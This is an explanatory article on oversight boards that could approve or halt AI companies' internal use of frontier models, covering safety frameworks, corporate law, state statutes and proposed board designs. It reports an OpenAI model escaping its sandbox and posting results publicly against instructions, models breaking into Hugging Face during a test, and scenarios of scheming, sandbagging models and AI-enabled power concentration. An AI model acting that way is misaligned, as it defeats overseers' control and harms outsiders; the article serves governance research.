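# Oversight boards with authority over AI companies' internal use of frontier models

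## Internal deployment and who decides on it

Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, use their models internally before selling them. Employees use them to write software, run experiments and analyse data, and other AI systems call on them too. This is usually called internal deployment. It can go on for months before the public hears of a model, and some models are never released. Some researchers want each developer to have an oversight board, a standing body with a defined right to information about internal deployment and a defined power to restrict or halt it. Whether such a board could do much depends on who makes decisions about internal deployment today and on what the term covers.

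### What counts as internal deployment

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, defines internal deployment as making a system available for use only within the organisation that developed it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) distinguishes internal deployment from release and from development, during which a system is not yet operational. A deployed system performs tasks and generates value. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) similarly divides the process into three stages. During research, staff train, test and use a model in sandboxes, isolated computing environments that limit what it can reach. Internal deployment starts when employees use the model for practical work, and external deployment starts when outsiders get access.

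A model in a sandboxed evaluation therefore falls outside the definition. Its testers want to measure it, and nobody relies on its output. But the distinction between evaluation and internal use can be unclear. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an unreleased model, built to work alone for very long periods, that the company had made available internally on a limited basis. OpenAI ran it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only to Slack. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted the results to a public code repository. OpenAI calls that run an internal evaluation but also presents it as a lesson from internal use, so the run fits two of the company's own three stages. Tests can also cause harm. The OpenAI models that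 broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test of their hacking ability, and a board with authority only over practical work would have had no say in it.

A model that writes the company's code is clearly an internal deployment. So is a model that supervises other models, although the company may think of it only as a safeguard. It does practical work around the clock, and people rely on its verdicts. Stix and colleagues regard small, specialised systems as unlikely to pose severe risks inside a company, but they name monitors of this kind as an exception. A reviewer who approves a coding agent because a second model watches it has in effect approved two internal deployments.

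Some models are never released outside the company that developed them. Stix and colleagues expect more of these, since a developer that keeps its best system to itself can speed up its own research without helping its competitors. Their example of a company moving in this direction is Safe Superintelligence, which has announced a single product, a safe superintelligence, and so would presumably keep every earlier system in-house. Checks tied to a launch date never happen for such models.

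The version of a model used inside a company can also differ from the public one. Developers train the public version to refuse harmful requests. Inside, as Kwon and Casper point out, researchers often work with "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and an internal system may be able to launch training runs or write to experimental code, which no outside customer's chatbot can do. Employees with the right permissions can rewrite the internal system's standing instructions. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's three-stage scheme, OpenAI staff can give an internally deployed model access to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. Outsiders cannot tell how often companies combine weak safeguards with broad permissions, and Stix and colleagues concede that their account of the differences is partly speculative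 for this reason.

### How much of it there is

Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its model Claude writes over 80 per cent of the company's internal code, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. OpenAI said, according to the same article, that it had increased the share of its computing power used to write internal AI code a hundredfold within six months. Taken literally, this means the share started at one per cent or less. In 2024, Google was generating a little more than a quarter of its new code with AI.

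These are the companies' own counts, and no outsider has checked them. They also measure how much the companies rely on AI more than how exposed they are to its risks. The share of code written by AI does not show how many agents are running at one time or what each is permitted to access, and a board would need to know both to judge what a halt would interrupt.

How long companies kept models internal before release is easier to establish, at least for older models. Stix and colleagues collected the public evidence. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before release, and it finished Voice Engine, a speech model, more than a year before showing it to the public. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out.

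### From the evaluation team to the board

Most of what outsiders know about these decisions comes from safety frameworks, which are developers' published policies on which capabilities or risks trigger which safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and sets two thresholds for each. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route, and "Critical" if it opens an unprecedented route to such harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

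For a model within the framework's scope, the evaluation team runs automated tests and writes up the results in a Capabilities Report. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, which judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and may ask for deeper testing. If it has, staff write a Safeguards Report on how the harm could come about and how well the planned protections work. The group then recommends deployment, asks for more evidence, or proposes other conditions. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. A committee of the board of directors can review decisions and demand reports, and the board itself can reverse a decision.

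OpenAI can begin much of its internal use of models without a new report to anyone. Its framework applies to every frontier model that it plans to release, but the only example of a purely internal system in scope is an agent that represents "a substantial increase in the capability frontier". A new research assistant does not need a report if it is only slightly better than the last one, or if an earlier Safeguards Report already addresses its risks. The Safety Advisory Group decides ambiguous cases, but OpenAI does not specify who identifies them and brings them to the group.

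Even for a model in scope, the safeguards focus more on external release than on internal use. At the High level for biology, the specific guidelines call for protections against misuse before external deployment. For cybersecurity, they add protections against a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, but only for "large-scale" internal deployment, which OpenAI does not quantify. For AI self-improvement, the category closest to how companies use their models internally, the only specific requirement at High is security controls. At the Critical level, the guidelines call for a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards.

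OpenAI also states that its leadership may decide without the Safety Advisory Group, which has no ability to "filibuster". The board can reverse leadership's decisions, but the procedure does not require the board's agreement before a use begins.

OpenAI's written rules have since changed. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European legal requirements, extends risk assessments to internally deployed models only "in some cases", and then only for the risk that a model circumvents oversight. In August 2026 OpenAI said that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework (The Free Press Journal, *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*). By November, it was requiring a safety review before a model could advance from research to internal deployment. This closes the widest gap in the written rules but leaves open who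 carries out the review. OpenAI adds only that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group.

It is harder to tell who makes these decisions in practice than what the formal procedure is. When OpenAI paused access to the long-running model described above and later restored it, its public account said "we" did both and mentioned no group or officer. Employees quoted in DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, which carries reporting by The New York Times, said that the company's president and its chief information security officer made many of the day-to-day decisions about security. These employees had a grievance, and their account concerns security more than deployment, but it is consistent with a procedure that leaves ordinary decisions to executives.

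The word "begin" is also hard to apply to internal use. Kwon and Casper observe that internal systems lack the release dates and stable versions that customers require. Engineers can retrain such a system on company data or connect it to another tool at any time. A rule requiring review before a new use starts therefore needs a test for when an old use has become a new one. OpenAI's 2025 approach was to include any significant change in deployment conditions that leaves existing reports out of date, which again relies on someone inside the company to notice the change.

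### Who has legal authority inside a company

A company's shareholders ordinarily elect its board of directors, which has legal authority over the business. The directors hire and dismiss the chief executive and delegate daily management to the executives. They can take back what they have delegated, so they can already order the company to stop any internal use they know about.

Boards often assign some of their powers to a smaller committee. Under the law of Delaware, where many large American companies incorporate, only directors can sit on such a committee. A panel of outside experts has to get its power from a contract, a board resolution or a clause in the company's charter. The choice matters because a board can usually repeal its own resolution by a simple vote, while a charter amendment normally also needs shareholder approval.

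Directors owe the company a fiduciary duty. They must act with care and put the interests of the company and its shareholders ahead of their own. A director can usually vote for an expensive halt without breaching this duty, though people sometimes assume otherwise. American courts generally defer to directors who inform themselves and act in good faith, and avoiding a disaster is an ordinary business reason for a halt. Directors probably feel more pressure to keep things running from the people who can vote them out than from the courts.

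The duty is looser still in a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against that purpose and the interests of people whom the company's conduct affects. Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company both have this form. It protects directors who want to stop something for the public's sake but does not oblige them to stop it. In Delaware, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how directors balance these interests.

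Two other arrangements change who chooses the directors. In one, a nonprofit parent controls the company through its power to appoint and remove the company's board. The parent has no shareholders, and its directors owe their duty to its charitable mission. The OpenAI Foundation is one such parent, and the committee that reviews OpenAI's safety decisions is part of the Foundation's board. In the other, a trust has the right to elect some of the company's directors, as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust does. This right gives the trustees influence over who will make future decisions about internal deployment, but it does not by itself let them stop a model that is already running.

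### Oversight boards and the bodies that resemble them

An oversight board, as the term is used here, must have both the right to know about a company's internal use of frontier models and the power to halt it. The board may be a committee of directors or a separate panel. Apollo Research's proposed Internal Deployment Overseeing Board is one design. Several other bodies have only that right or only that power, or have both on different terms.

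| Body | Its task | Can it halt an internal use? | Source of its authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight board | Rules on internal deployment | Yes | Charter, board resolution or contract |
| Advisory council | Gives opinions | No | Management's invitation |
| Auditor | Checks whether controls exist and work | No | Appointment by the company |
| Embedded evaluator | Tests models and safeguards from inside | No | Agreement with the developer |
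| Regulator | Enforces the law on all developers | Only if a statute allows it | Statute |

A board's name is a poor guide to whether it can block a decision or only advise on it. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, a short news item for Bloomberg, reported the company's plan for a "Frontier Risk Council". OpenAI described it as an advisory group that would bring in experienced cyber defenders to work closely with its teams, although the name suggests a body with the power to refuse.

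An auditor has more reach than an adviser and does a different job. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) argues for a permanent internal team that checks controls at every level, from individual models to company governance, and keeps checking as systems change. Such a team could find that staff had skipped a required review, but someone else would decide whether the use should continue. The paper leaves the division of labour between auditors, outside evaluators, safety teams and boards to future research, so the table separates these roles more sharply than companies have so far in practice.

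Embedded evaluators, the newest of these bodies, are outside assessors who work inside a developer with access to some of its internal systems. OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November 2026. Apollo's team of six is to spend four months inside the company, testing claims that include whether models have not attempted subversion during internal use. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but objected that they have less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had pledged in September. Apollo can publish findings that OpenAI dislikes, and OpenAI may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. But even full access would not make the assessors an oversight board, because the published terms let them report after their work is done and give them no authority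 to stop a model while it runs.

A regulator differs from all of these because the company cannot dismiss it, but its authority over internal deployment is currently limited. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats it as an open question whether the European Union's main AI law applies to internal deployment. Kwon and Casper are somewhat more confident that it does. They read the law as covering systems that a company puts into service for its own use, with a narrow exemption for systems that serve only scientific research. In their analysis, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mention internal use, but both rely on the word "extensively" without defining it and call for risk summaries that no independent party verifies. A proposed federal law would let officials demand code and model weights, but its enforcement provisions would apply only once a company released the system.

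## The argument for a dedicated board, and the objections

Most of the case for an oversight board comes from Stix and colleagues, who propose one, and from Kwon and Casper, who do not but who document the gaps it would fill. Put in order, the argument has five premises:

1. Frontier developers use their most capable models internally first, often for long periods.
2. Serious harm can come from a model that nobody outside the company can use.
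3. The people who decide on internal use gain from going ahead.
4. Law and outside scrutiny apply mostly to released models.
5. A body that knows about internal use and can halt it would decide better than the present arrangement does.

Someone could accept the first four and still think that better reporting would be enough.

### Internal use comes first

Companies have access to their own models "first" almost by definition, since a model exists inside a company before anyone outside can use it. That they have it "often for long periods" is an empirical claim, and the best evidence for it is becoming dated, because the gaps that outsiders have documented, such as GPT-4's six months inside OpenAI, involve models that are now several generations old.

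A sceptic can add that developers make money by selling access to their models, so a company that keeps its best model to itself gives up revenue and lets rivals win its customers. Stix and colleagues expect this incentive to weaken. AI researchers are a developer's scarcest and most valuable labour, and once a model can do their work, using it privately may earn more than selling access to it. Nobody outside the companies can yet check this forecast.

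The argument still holds when the gap between first internal use and release is short, because the amount of work a model does before release matters more than the number of months. According to Kwon and Casper, Anthropic's chief executive said in 2025 that AI generated about 90 per cent of the company's internal code. Anthropic disclosed a lower figure, "over 80 per cent", in 2026, so the two presumably count different things. On either count, a new model starts doing consequential work soon after staff get access to it. Internal use also continues after release.

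### Harm without a release

Stix and colleagues concentrate on two scenarios. In one, the company loses control of its own research. It fails to detect a scheming model, a misaligned one that hides its aims and pursues them strategically, and assigns it AI research or even has it replace safety researchers. The work requires access to code and computing power, so the model acquires resources in the ordinary course of its job. If it has also taken over safety work, it is helping to look for its own misalignment. With permission to start training runs, it could also influence its successors. Kwon and Casper doubt that any single checkpoint would capture the combined risk.

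The other scenario could happen even with an aligned model. A developer uses AI to improve its AI, and each improved system speeds up the next round, a process often called an intelligence explosion. The company then pulls far ahead of everyone else. If only a few insiders can use the result, they could accumulate economic and political power that nobody outside can see or check. A perfectly obedient model would remove the danger of scheming but make this danger worse. Stix and colleagues think such a concentration of power could disrupt democratic institutions, either gradually or abruptly.

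Nobody has observed either catastrophe. The case for treating them as urgent also depends partly on forecasts by the heads of AI companies, who have commercial reasons to predict rapid progress.

For loss of control, smaller events now provide some evidence. The break-in at Hugging Face and the sandbox escape by OpenAI's long-running model show that an AI system can exceed its limits and affect outsiders without being released. They do not show scheming, since breaking a rule to finish a task is very different from pursuing a hidden plan. OpenAI nevertheless plans for something closer to the loss-of-control scenario. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, the middle tier for loss of control describes a model that reliably evades detection and can insert flaws into software that survive expert review. The company calls most of this tier system exploratory.

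The power scenario is less well supported. Courts, elections, competitors and governments all constrain a company, and its insiders would need an enormous lead to escape them all. The best reply is that these constraints work only if someone outside the company notices what it is doing. Even someone who thinks the scenario is unlikely therefore has good reason to want information about internal use.

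### What the decision-makers stand to gain

At OpenAI, the chief executive makes or delegates the final decision and is also responsible for the company's commercial success. Stix and colleagues describe the competition as "winner takes all", because the company furthest ahead in automating research is also best placed to extend its lead. Kwon and Casper point out that isolating a model from the internet, vetting suppliers and monitoring insiders all require money up front and delay deployment, while a rival that accepts more risk gets the benefits sooner.

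In a disaster, executives could also lose their companies, their reputations and perhaps their liberty, and some of them have worried publicly about AI for years. They may therefore not always choose speed.

A developer would bear only part of the loss from an accident caused by its internal use of a model. Suppose a use is worth 2 billion dollars to the developer and carries a 1 per cent chance of an accident that would cost the developer 100 billion dollars and everyone else 400 billion. The developer's expected loss is 1 billion, so it expects to gain 1 billion overall and proceeds. Counting everyone's losses, the expected loss is 5 billion, which is 3 billion more than the use is worth. Even a sincere executive acting in the developer's interests would therefore make the wrong decision.

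The figures are invented, and they omit the benefits of faster research to outsiders, in medicine for example. If those benefits exceeded 3 billion dollars, the developer's decision to go ahead would be right. The conflict of interest is a reason to distrust the developer's decisions, but it doesn't show which ones are wrong. A board with no stake in the benefits could make the opposite mistake and block work that should go ahead.

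### What the law requires on internal use

Three American states have laws aimed at frontier developers. California's SB 53, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), came first. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) repeat much of SB 53's wording. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley. The main duties in Illinois start a year later.

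The heaviest duties in all three fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above 500 million dollars in the previous year. Such a company must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework has to cover three matters that bear on internal use:

- how the company reviews risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model or use it "extensively" inside;
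- how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight;
- which internal governance practices ensure that it carries all this out.

The company must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. It must publish a transparency report only when it "deploys" a model, which all three laws define as making the model available to a third party.

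| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the internal-use summaries | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency |
| Who can change the three-month schedule | The developer | The developer, if the office agrees | The developer, if the agency agrees |
| Usual deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
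| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Staff warnings passed to directors | Every quarter | No such rule | Every quarter |

None of the three laws requires an oversight board; each requires "internal governance practices" and leaves their form to the company. Illinois goes furthest, with a law that Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes as the first in the country to mandate third-party audits of large AI developers. The auditor's report must assess the company's internal controls, including whether it has designated and empowered senior people to implement them. A company could satisfy an auditor on this point with an executive who reports to the chief executive.

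California's law already requires an anonymous reporting channel and quarterly summaries for directors, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) also lists these as ways Illinois goes beyond California. Both requirements matter for internal use because they give directors some information that has not come through management.

These laws would strengthen a board that a company chose to create, because they penalize developers that don't comply with their own frameworks. If the framework gave the board the power to halt internal use, ignoring the board would break the law. The civil penalty is up to $1 million per violation in California and up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York. The company could still amend the framework, but it would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.

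According to Kwon and Casper, developers that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must assess and mitigate systemic risks throughout a model's life, including before it reaches the market, and report serious incidents even if they never release the model. Developers define their own risk tiers and decide what level of risk is acceptable. They must submit detailed reports on a model when they place it on the market. For a model used only internally, regulators mainly receive the company's high-level safety framework.

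Kwon and Casper do not mention any duty in the Code to create a board with power over internal use, and OpenAI has not created one to comply with the Code. OpenAI assigns oversight of systemic risk for European purposes to the existing directors of its Irish subsidiary. It sends material updates to its framework to those directors and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

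So internal use is no longer entirely unregulated, and Stix and colleagues' own findings weaken the fourth premise. They examined more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts and found that "deploy" could usually be read to cover more than public or commercial release. The three states' laws define the word too narrowly for that reading, but they regulate internal use separately.

The public learns much less about internal use than about released models, and officials learn about it mostly from summaries that companies write. California's legislators chose this arrangement. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments replaced public disclosure of risk assessments for internally used models with confidential summaries. The same amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. An official in New York or California who reads a worrying summary can investigate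 a violation and seek a fine, but neither state's law provides a procedure for ordering a company to stop an internal use because it is dangerous.

The state definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out most of the power scenario. It requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident in which a model helps create a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. A few executives using an obedient model to gain political influence would normally meet none of these conditions. A board could have a wider remit than the statutes.

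### When information would be enough

Companies use frontier models internally for long periods, this use could cause harm, and little law covers it. Together, these facts show that someone not involved in the decisions should know what is happening, but not that this person should be able to stop it. An auditor with good access or a regulator with better reports would also meet the need for outside knowledge.

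The case for a power to halt starts with the conflict of interest, because better information would be enough if executives weighed everyone's losses as heavily as the company's. The case also needs a stronger claim, that some harms would spread too fast or be too hard to reverse for a fine or lawsuit to repair. The loss-of-control scenario fits this description, since a model that has already altered its successors may be difficult to remove. A slow accumulation of power, however, might leave legislators or courts time to act if someone told them about it.

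Even together, these claims do not show that a new body is needed, because a company's directors can already order a halt. The obvious alternative is to give the existing board of directors much better information, which would be cheaper and would not change anyone's powers. A dedicated board is justified only if it would do better than this, either because directors also answer to shareholders or because they meet too rarely and know too little about AI to use what they are told. This step depends on the fifth premise, which is the hardest of the five to support with direct evidence.

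### Would a board decide better?

An engineer who builds these systems might object that outsiders cannot judge the technical questions. Whether a safeguard will hold depends on details of training and testing that perhaps a dozen people understand. Part-time board members reading a summary will either defer to those people, in which case the board adds nothing, or overrule them out of ignorance. Internal systems also change weekly, so the summary may be out of date when the board meets.

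The objection is right about measurement, and a board without its own technical staff would be in a poor position. But the final decision is only partly technical. OpenAI says that its finding on whether a model has crossed a threshold reflects "a holistic judgment", and it treats one-off test results as a lower bound on what a model can do. Someone must then decide how much of the remaining risk to accept on other people's behalf. Engineers have no special authority on this question, and chief executives also rely on summaries to answer it. Without rerunning the tests, a board can ask staff what evidence would change their minds and refuse to proceed if they cannot name any.

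Company leaders are likely to object most strongly to delay. If a board makes a careful developer halt an important internal use for two months while less careful rivals carry on, those rivals take the lead, and the world ends up less safe than it would have been without the board. A halt to internal use sets the developer back especially far because the model was speeding up its research.

The delay caused by a halt depends on how much the company relies on the model. If a model makes research *s* times as fast, and staff work at their old speed during a halt of *t* weeks, the company falls behind schedule by *t*(1 − 1/*s*) weeks. An eight-week halt delays research by 1.6 weeks if the model makes it a quarter faster, and by 6.4 weeks if the model makes it five times as fast. The delay would be longer if staff had forgotten how to work without the model. Halts therefore cause longer delays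 as models become more useful for research, which is also when loss of control becomes more plausible. A board that finds it easy to halt use of a model today may find it very hard later.

Several replies weaken this objection without removing it. Every developer tends to regard itself as the careful one, so all of them can make the same argument. A halt can be narrow. For example, a board might withdraw a model's permission to start training runs but let staff keep using it for ordinary coding. A board can also weigh the risk of losing a lead and refuse less often because of it, and a chief executive who wanted to stop would face the same risk. But no single company's board can solve the whole problem, because only an agreement or a law can slow competitors as well.

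Campaigners for regulation have reason to worry that a board might change too little. A company could tell legislators that a new law was unnecessary because independent people had approved its internal use of AI. If the board almost never refused, its approval would lend credibility to decisions the company would have made anyway, and outsiders would worry less without being any safer.

The history of SB 53 is mixed evidence on this point. California's legislature found that the major developers had voluntarily adopted safety frameworks, but that their reporting was not consistent or sufficient across the industry. It then made such frameworks compulsory. Voluntary practice gave legislators a model to copy and did not stop them from acting. But the law still lets companies set their own risk thresholds, as the voluntary frameworks had done. Legislation might likewise copy a voluntary board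 along with its original weaknesses.

Stix and colleagues propose the board as one layer of protection among several, alongside joint emergency plans and information sharing with government agencies, and not as a substitute for law. They address their recommendations to companies because of their report's limited scope, and say this is not a judgment about where future intervention would work best. The board could still create false assurance, but that danger would be smaller if outsiders could learn how often the board refused and whether management complied.

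The last objection applies the power scenario to the board itself. If it is dangerous for a handful of executives to control a very capable system without a check, it may also be dangerous for five or seven unelected people to decide whether a company can use it. The public would have no more say over the board members than over the executives. Board members might block a project for political reasons, favour a competitor or come under the influence of a government. They could also halt safety research that depends on the model.

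A board that can only refuse cannot direct the model towards its members' own ends, as executives can. Requiring both groups to agree also makes it harder for either to abuse the model alone. But board members can ask for something in return for their approval, such as a change of strategy or an appointment, and they would then be helping to run the company. A rule that they may refuse only in writing and on stated safety grounds would give them less to bargain with, though somebody would still have to judge whether the grounds were genuine.

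## What the proposed boards would look like

An oversight board's design determines whether executives could bypass it or its members could misuse their position. Stix and colleagues' plan, which they call a first prototype, comes closest to a full oversight board. It divides the work between an Internal Deployment Team (IDT), made up of the developer's own technical and governance staff, and an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board (IDOB), which is independent of those staff and makes the final decision. Other designs rely on the company's directors or on outsiders under contract, and one would only improve the information that directors receive.

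### A team that tests and a board that decides

The company would first write three documents. One would extend its safety framework to internal use, so that test results trigger safeguards before staff get a model as well as before customers do. An internal usage policy would list who may use a particular model and for what. An oversight framework would define the IDOB's authority and how it would enforce the other two documents.

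A new model would then go through six steps:

1. The IDT tests the model, with help from outside experts, and applies the safeguards that the company has promised for those test results.
2. The IDT sends the IDOB a report on the tests and safeguards, along with a system card, which describes what the model can do. The IDOB may ask for more tests or more information.
3. The IDOB decides whether the company may use the model internally. If it agrees, it writes the usage policy.
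4. The IDT learns of the decision and only then opens the model to the approved staff and AI systems.
5. The IDOB passes selected information to staff and government agencies.
6. The IDT keeps testing the model and enforcing the limits on its use, and the IDOB reviews that use with the team's technical help.

The fourth step gives the IDOB an approval right, so a use may not begin until the board agrees. The model stays locked if members are undecided or cannot meet, whereas if the board had only a veto, the use could go ahead during the same delay.

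Stix and colleagues want the IDT to test, at a minimum, whether the model schemes and whether the company could keep control of it. A scheming model could deliberately do badly on other tests, such as one of its knowledge of biological weapons, and make their results worthless. They also suggest that companies and outside researchers develop "coup evaluations", which would measure a model's ability and inclination to help someone seize power.

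The IDOB can attach conditions to its approval. It might require the company to limit the share of critical code the model writes on its own, have a person authorise that code before anyone runs it, or confine the model to a separate part of the network. The usage policy might give security researchers full access and the sales department none. In the most extreme case, the board could refuse all internal use.

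The plan is less clear about which models the board would review. Stix and colleagues limit the plan to highly advanced systems and describe it as built on tripwires, so a company doesn't have to do anything until a model meets a trigger condition. In their step-by-step version, however, the board rules on a new system regardless of its test results. The company sets the tripwires, so if the board reviews only the models that trip them, the company can keep most models from review by setting the thresholds high.

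The plan also doesn't describe how the board would withdraw an approval. It suggests daily reviews of internal use, regular audits of permissions and automatic lockouts after violations. A board that writes the usage policy could presumably rewrite it to bar everyone from using the model, but a chief executive who had built a quarter's research around the model might dispute that. A company adopting the plan would need to settle in its oversight framework whether the board has this power.

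The IDOB also depends heavily on the IDT, whose members are company employees who run the tests, write the report and enforce the decision. Board members can consult outside experts, and Stix and colleagues propose that an independent third party run an anonymous reporting channel to the board. But members would still usually start from what the company's own staff had chosen to measure.

### Experts or officials

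The two main options for members are employees and independent outside experts appointed by the company. Stix and colleagues prefer outsiders because they have fewer conflicts of interest and may be more willing to open further inquiries. The outside experts could form a new board or a separate group within an outside board that the company already has. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that several developers founded, might fill this role for a time, but it would have its own conflict of interest because its members compete with the company under review.

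Stix and colleagues caution in a footnote that an outside board may still fail, depending on how much authority it ends up with and who can disband it or overrule its decisions. They cite OpenAI's previous board, which dismissed the chief executive in 2023, only for him to return within days. The caveat applies to their first option, in which the company would appoint the experts and write the oversight framework that gives them their authority. They leave the details of that framework to later research.

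In the other option, officials from selected government agencies would make up the IDOB once models became capable enough to raise national security concerns. They might require staff to pass background checks or obtain security clearances before using a model. In a third, intermediate option, outside experts would run the board, but a government agency would see the same information and could veto certain decisions when the stakes were high.

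A government board is closer to the precedents that Stix and colleagues cite from other industries, in which a government body grants permission and the applicant cannot dismiss that body. An American laboratory must register with the Department of Health and Human Services before it may possess certain dangerous pathogens. A manufacturer needs a permit from the Environmental Protection Agency to test an unregistered pesticide.

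A board of government officials would probably be only as cautious as the government that employs them. President Trump has rejected calls to slow AI development, arguing that the United States must keep its lead over China, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Officials who shared that view might approve uses that independent experts would refuse. If officials came to treat their approval as an instruction, a company could also be unable to stop a project that the government wanted to continue.

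### A committee of the company's own directors

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is now his administration's term for AI. The document is two pages long, including a page of signatures, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies commit themselves to four layers of controls and audits:

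1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and they are meant to prevent models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
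4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the whole arrangement.

The committee receives reports from the teams that run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and it must ensure that the company fixes the problems they find. The signatories left open how it would do this. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which follows the accord's text closely, does not mention approval before a use begins, a power to stop a use or a deadline for fixes.

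The meaning of "deployment" is also unclear. If it covers internal deployment, the first layer applies from the day staff start using a model. A company that interpreted it as narrowly as in the state laws could leave out much of its internal use. The clause about hacking is more helpful, because break-ins like the one at Hugging Face can happen before a model is released.

A committee of directors has an advantage over an outside panel, because the full board can give it the authority to halt an internal use. A company could claim to have implemented the fourth layer whether it authorises its committee to suspend any model at once or has it read four reports a year and write to the chief executive about anything worrying.

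Nobody outside the companies has the job of telling these two apart. The signatories did not create a common auditor or choose a single testing method, according to Business Standard, though they agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The Accord also creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding". In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Londono (2026) was more favourable in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He called the Accord in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but noted that it leaves some questions about frontier AI unanswered.

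According to the text quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the signatories accepted that it may make sense to turn the commitments into law over time. If legislators copied the fourth layer as it stands, they would require every developer to have a committee but would not require the committee to have the power to stop anything.

Trump also said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. He named no members and did not explain how the committee would work. It could become something like an official version of the IDOB, but it could just as easily be an advisory council.

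### A board that binds the company by contract

An outside panel's decisions can have legal force if the company signs a contract with the panel. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) sets out the choices a company would face about the board's responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision-making and resources. It defines an ethics board broadly, as a collective body intended to promote an organisation's ethical behaviour, so the term covers advisory boards as well as boards whose decisions bind the company.

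Their paper covers model releases and research publications, so a company would have to extend the board's remit to internal use. The legal choices would be much the same. An internal board consists of employees, who can get information easily and understand how the company works, but management or the directors can disband it, and its decisions have little or no legal force. An external board is a separate legal entity whose contract with the company can make its decisions binding.

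The board's decisions would be "binding" only in a limited sense. Schuett and colleagues point out that the board cannot force the company to obey, and that the worst legal consequence of disobedience is liability under the contract. If an internal use were worth $2 billion to the developer and the penalty for ignoring the board were $50 million, the developer would make more money by paying the penalty than by obeying. The contract might also let the company's directors override the board, for example by the same voting majority.

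At the time of the paper, only Meta's Oversight Board could make binding decisions. It rules on whether posts should stay on Facebook and Instagram. Meta funds a trust and appoints its trustees, who appoint the board's members and manage the company that employs those members under contract. This shows that a large technology company can hand a class of decisions to outsiders. But restoring a post does Meta almost no harm, whereas a developer that loses a research model for a month could lose its lead.

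A board without binding powers can still pressure a company. Its members can publish their decision or resign, and employees can threaten to leave. Nine of the eleven members of an ethics board at Axon, which makes tasers, resigned after the company announced plans for taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting the board. Members would probably find it harder to publicize a dispute over internal deployment, because they would have promised to keep the details of an unreleased model secret.

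Procedural rules affect whether a board can act when it needs to. According to Schuett and colleagues, requiring too large a majority or too many members present can bias a board towards inaction, and a board that cannot call its own meetings cannot respond to an emergency. The Axon board had two official meetings a year. If a board on that schedule had the right to approve internal models, it would either hold up research for months or have to let staff go ahead without its approval.

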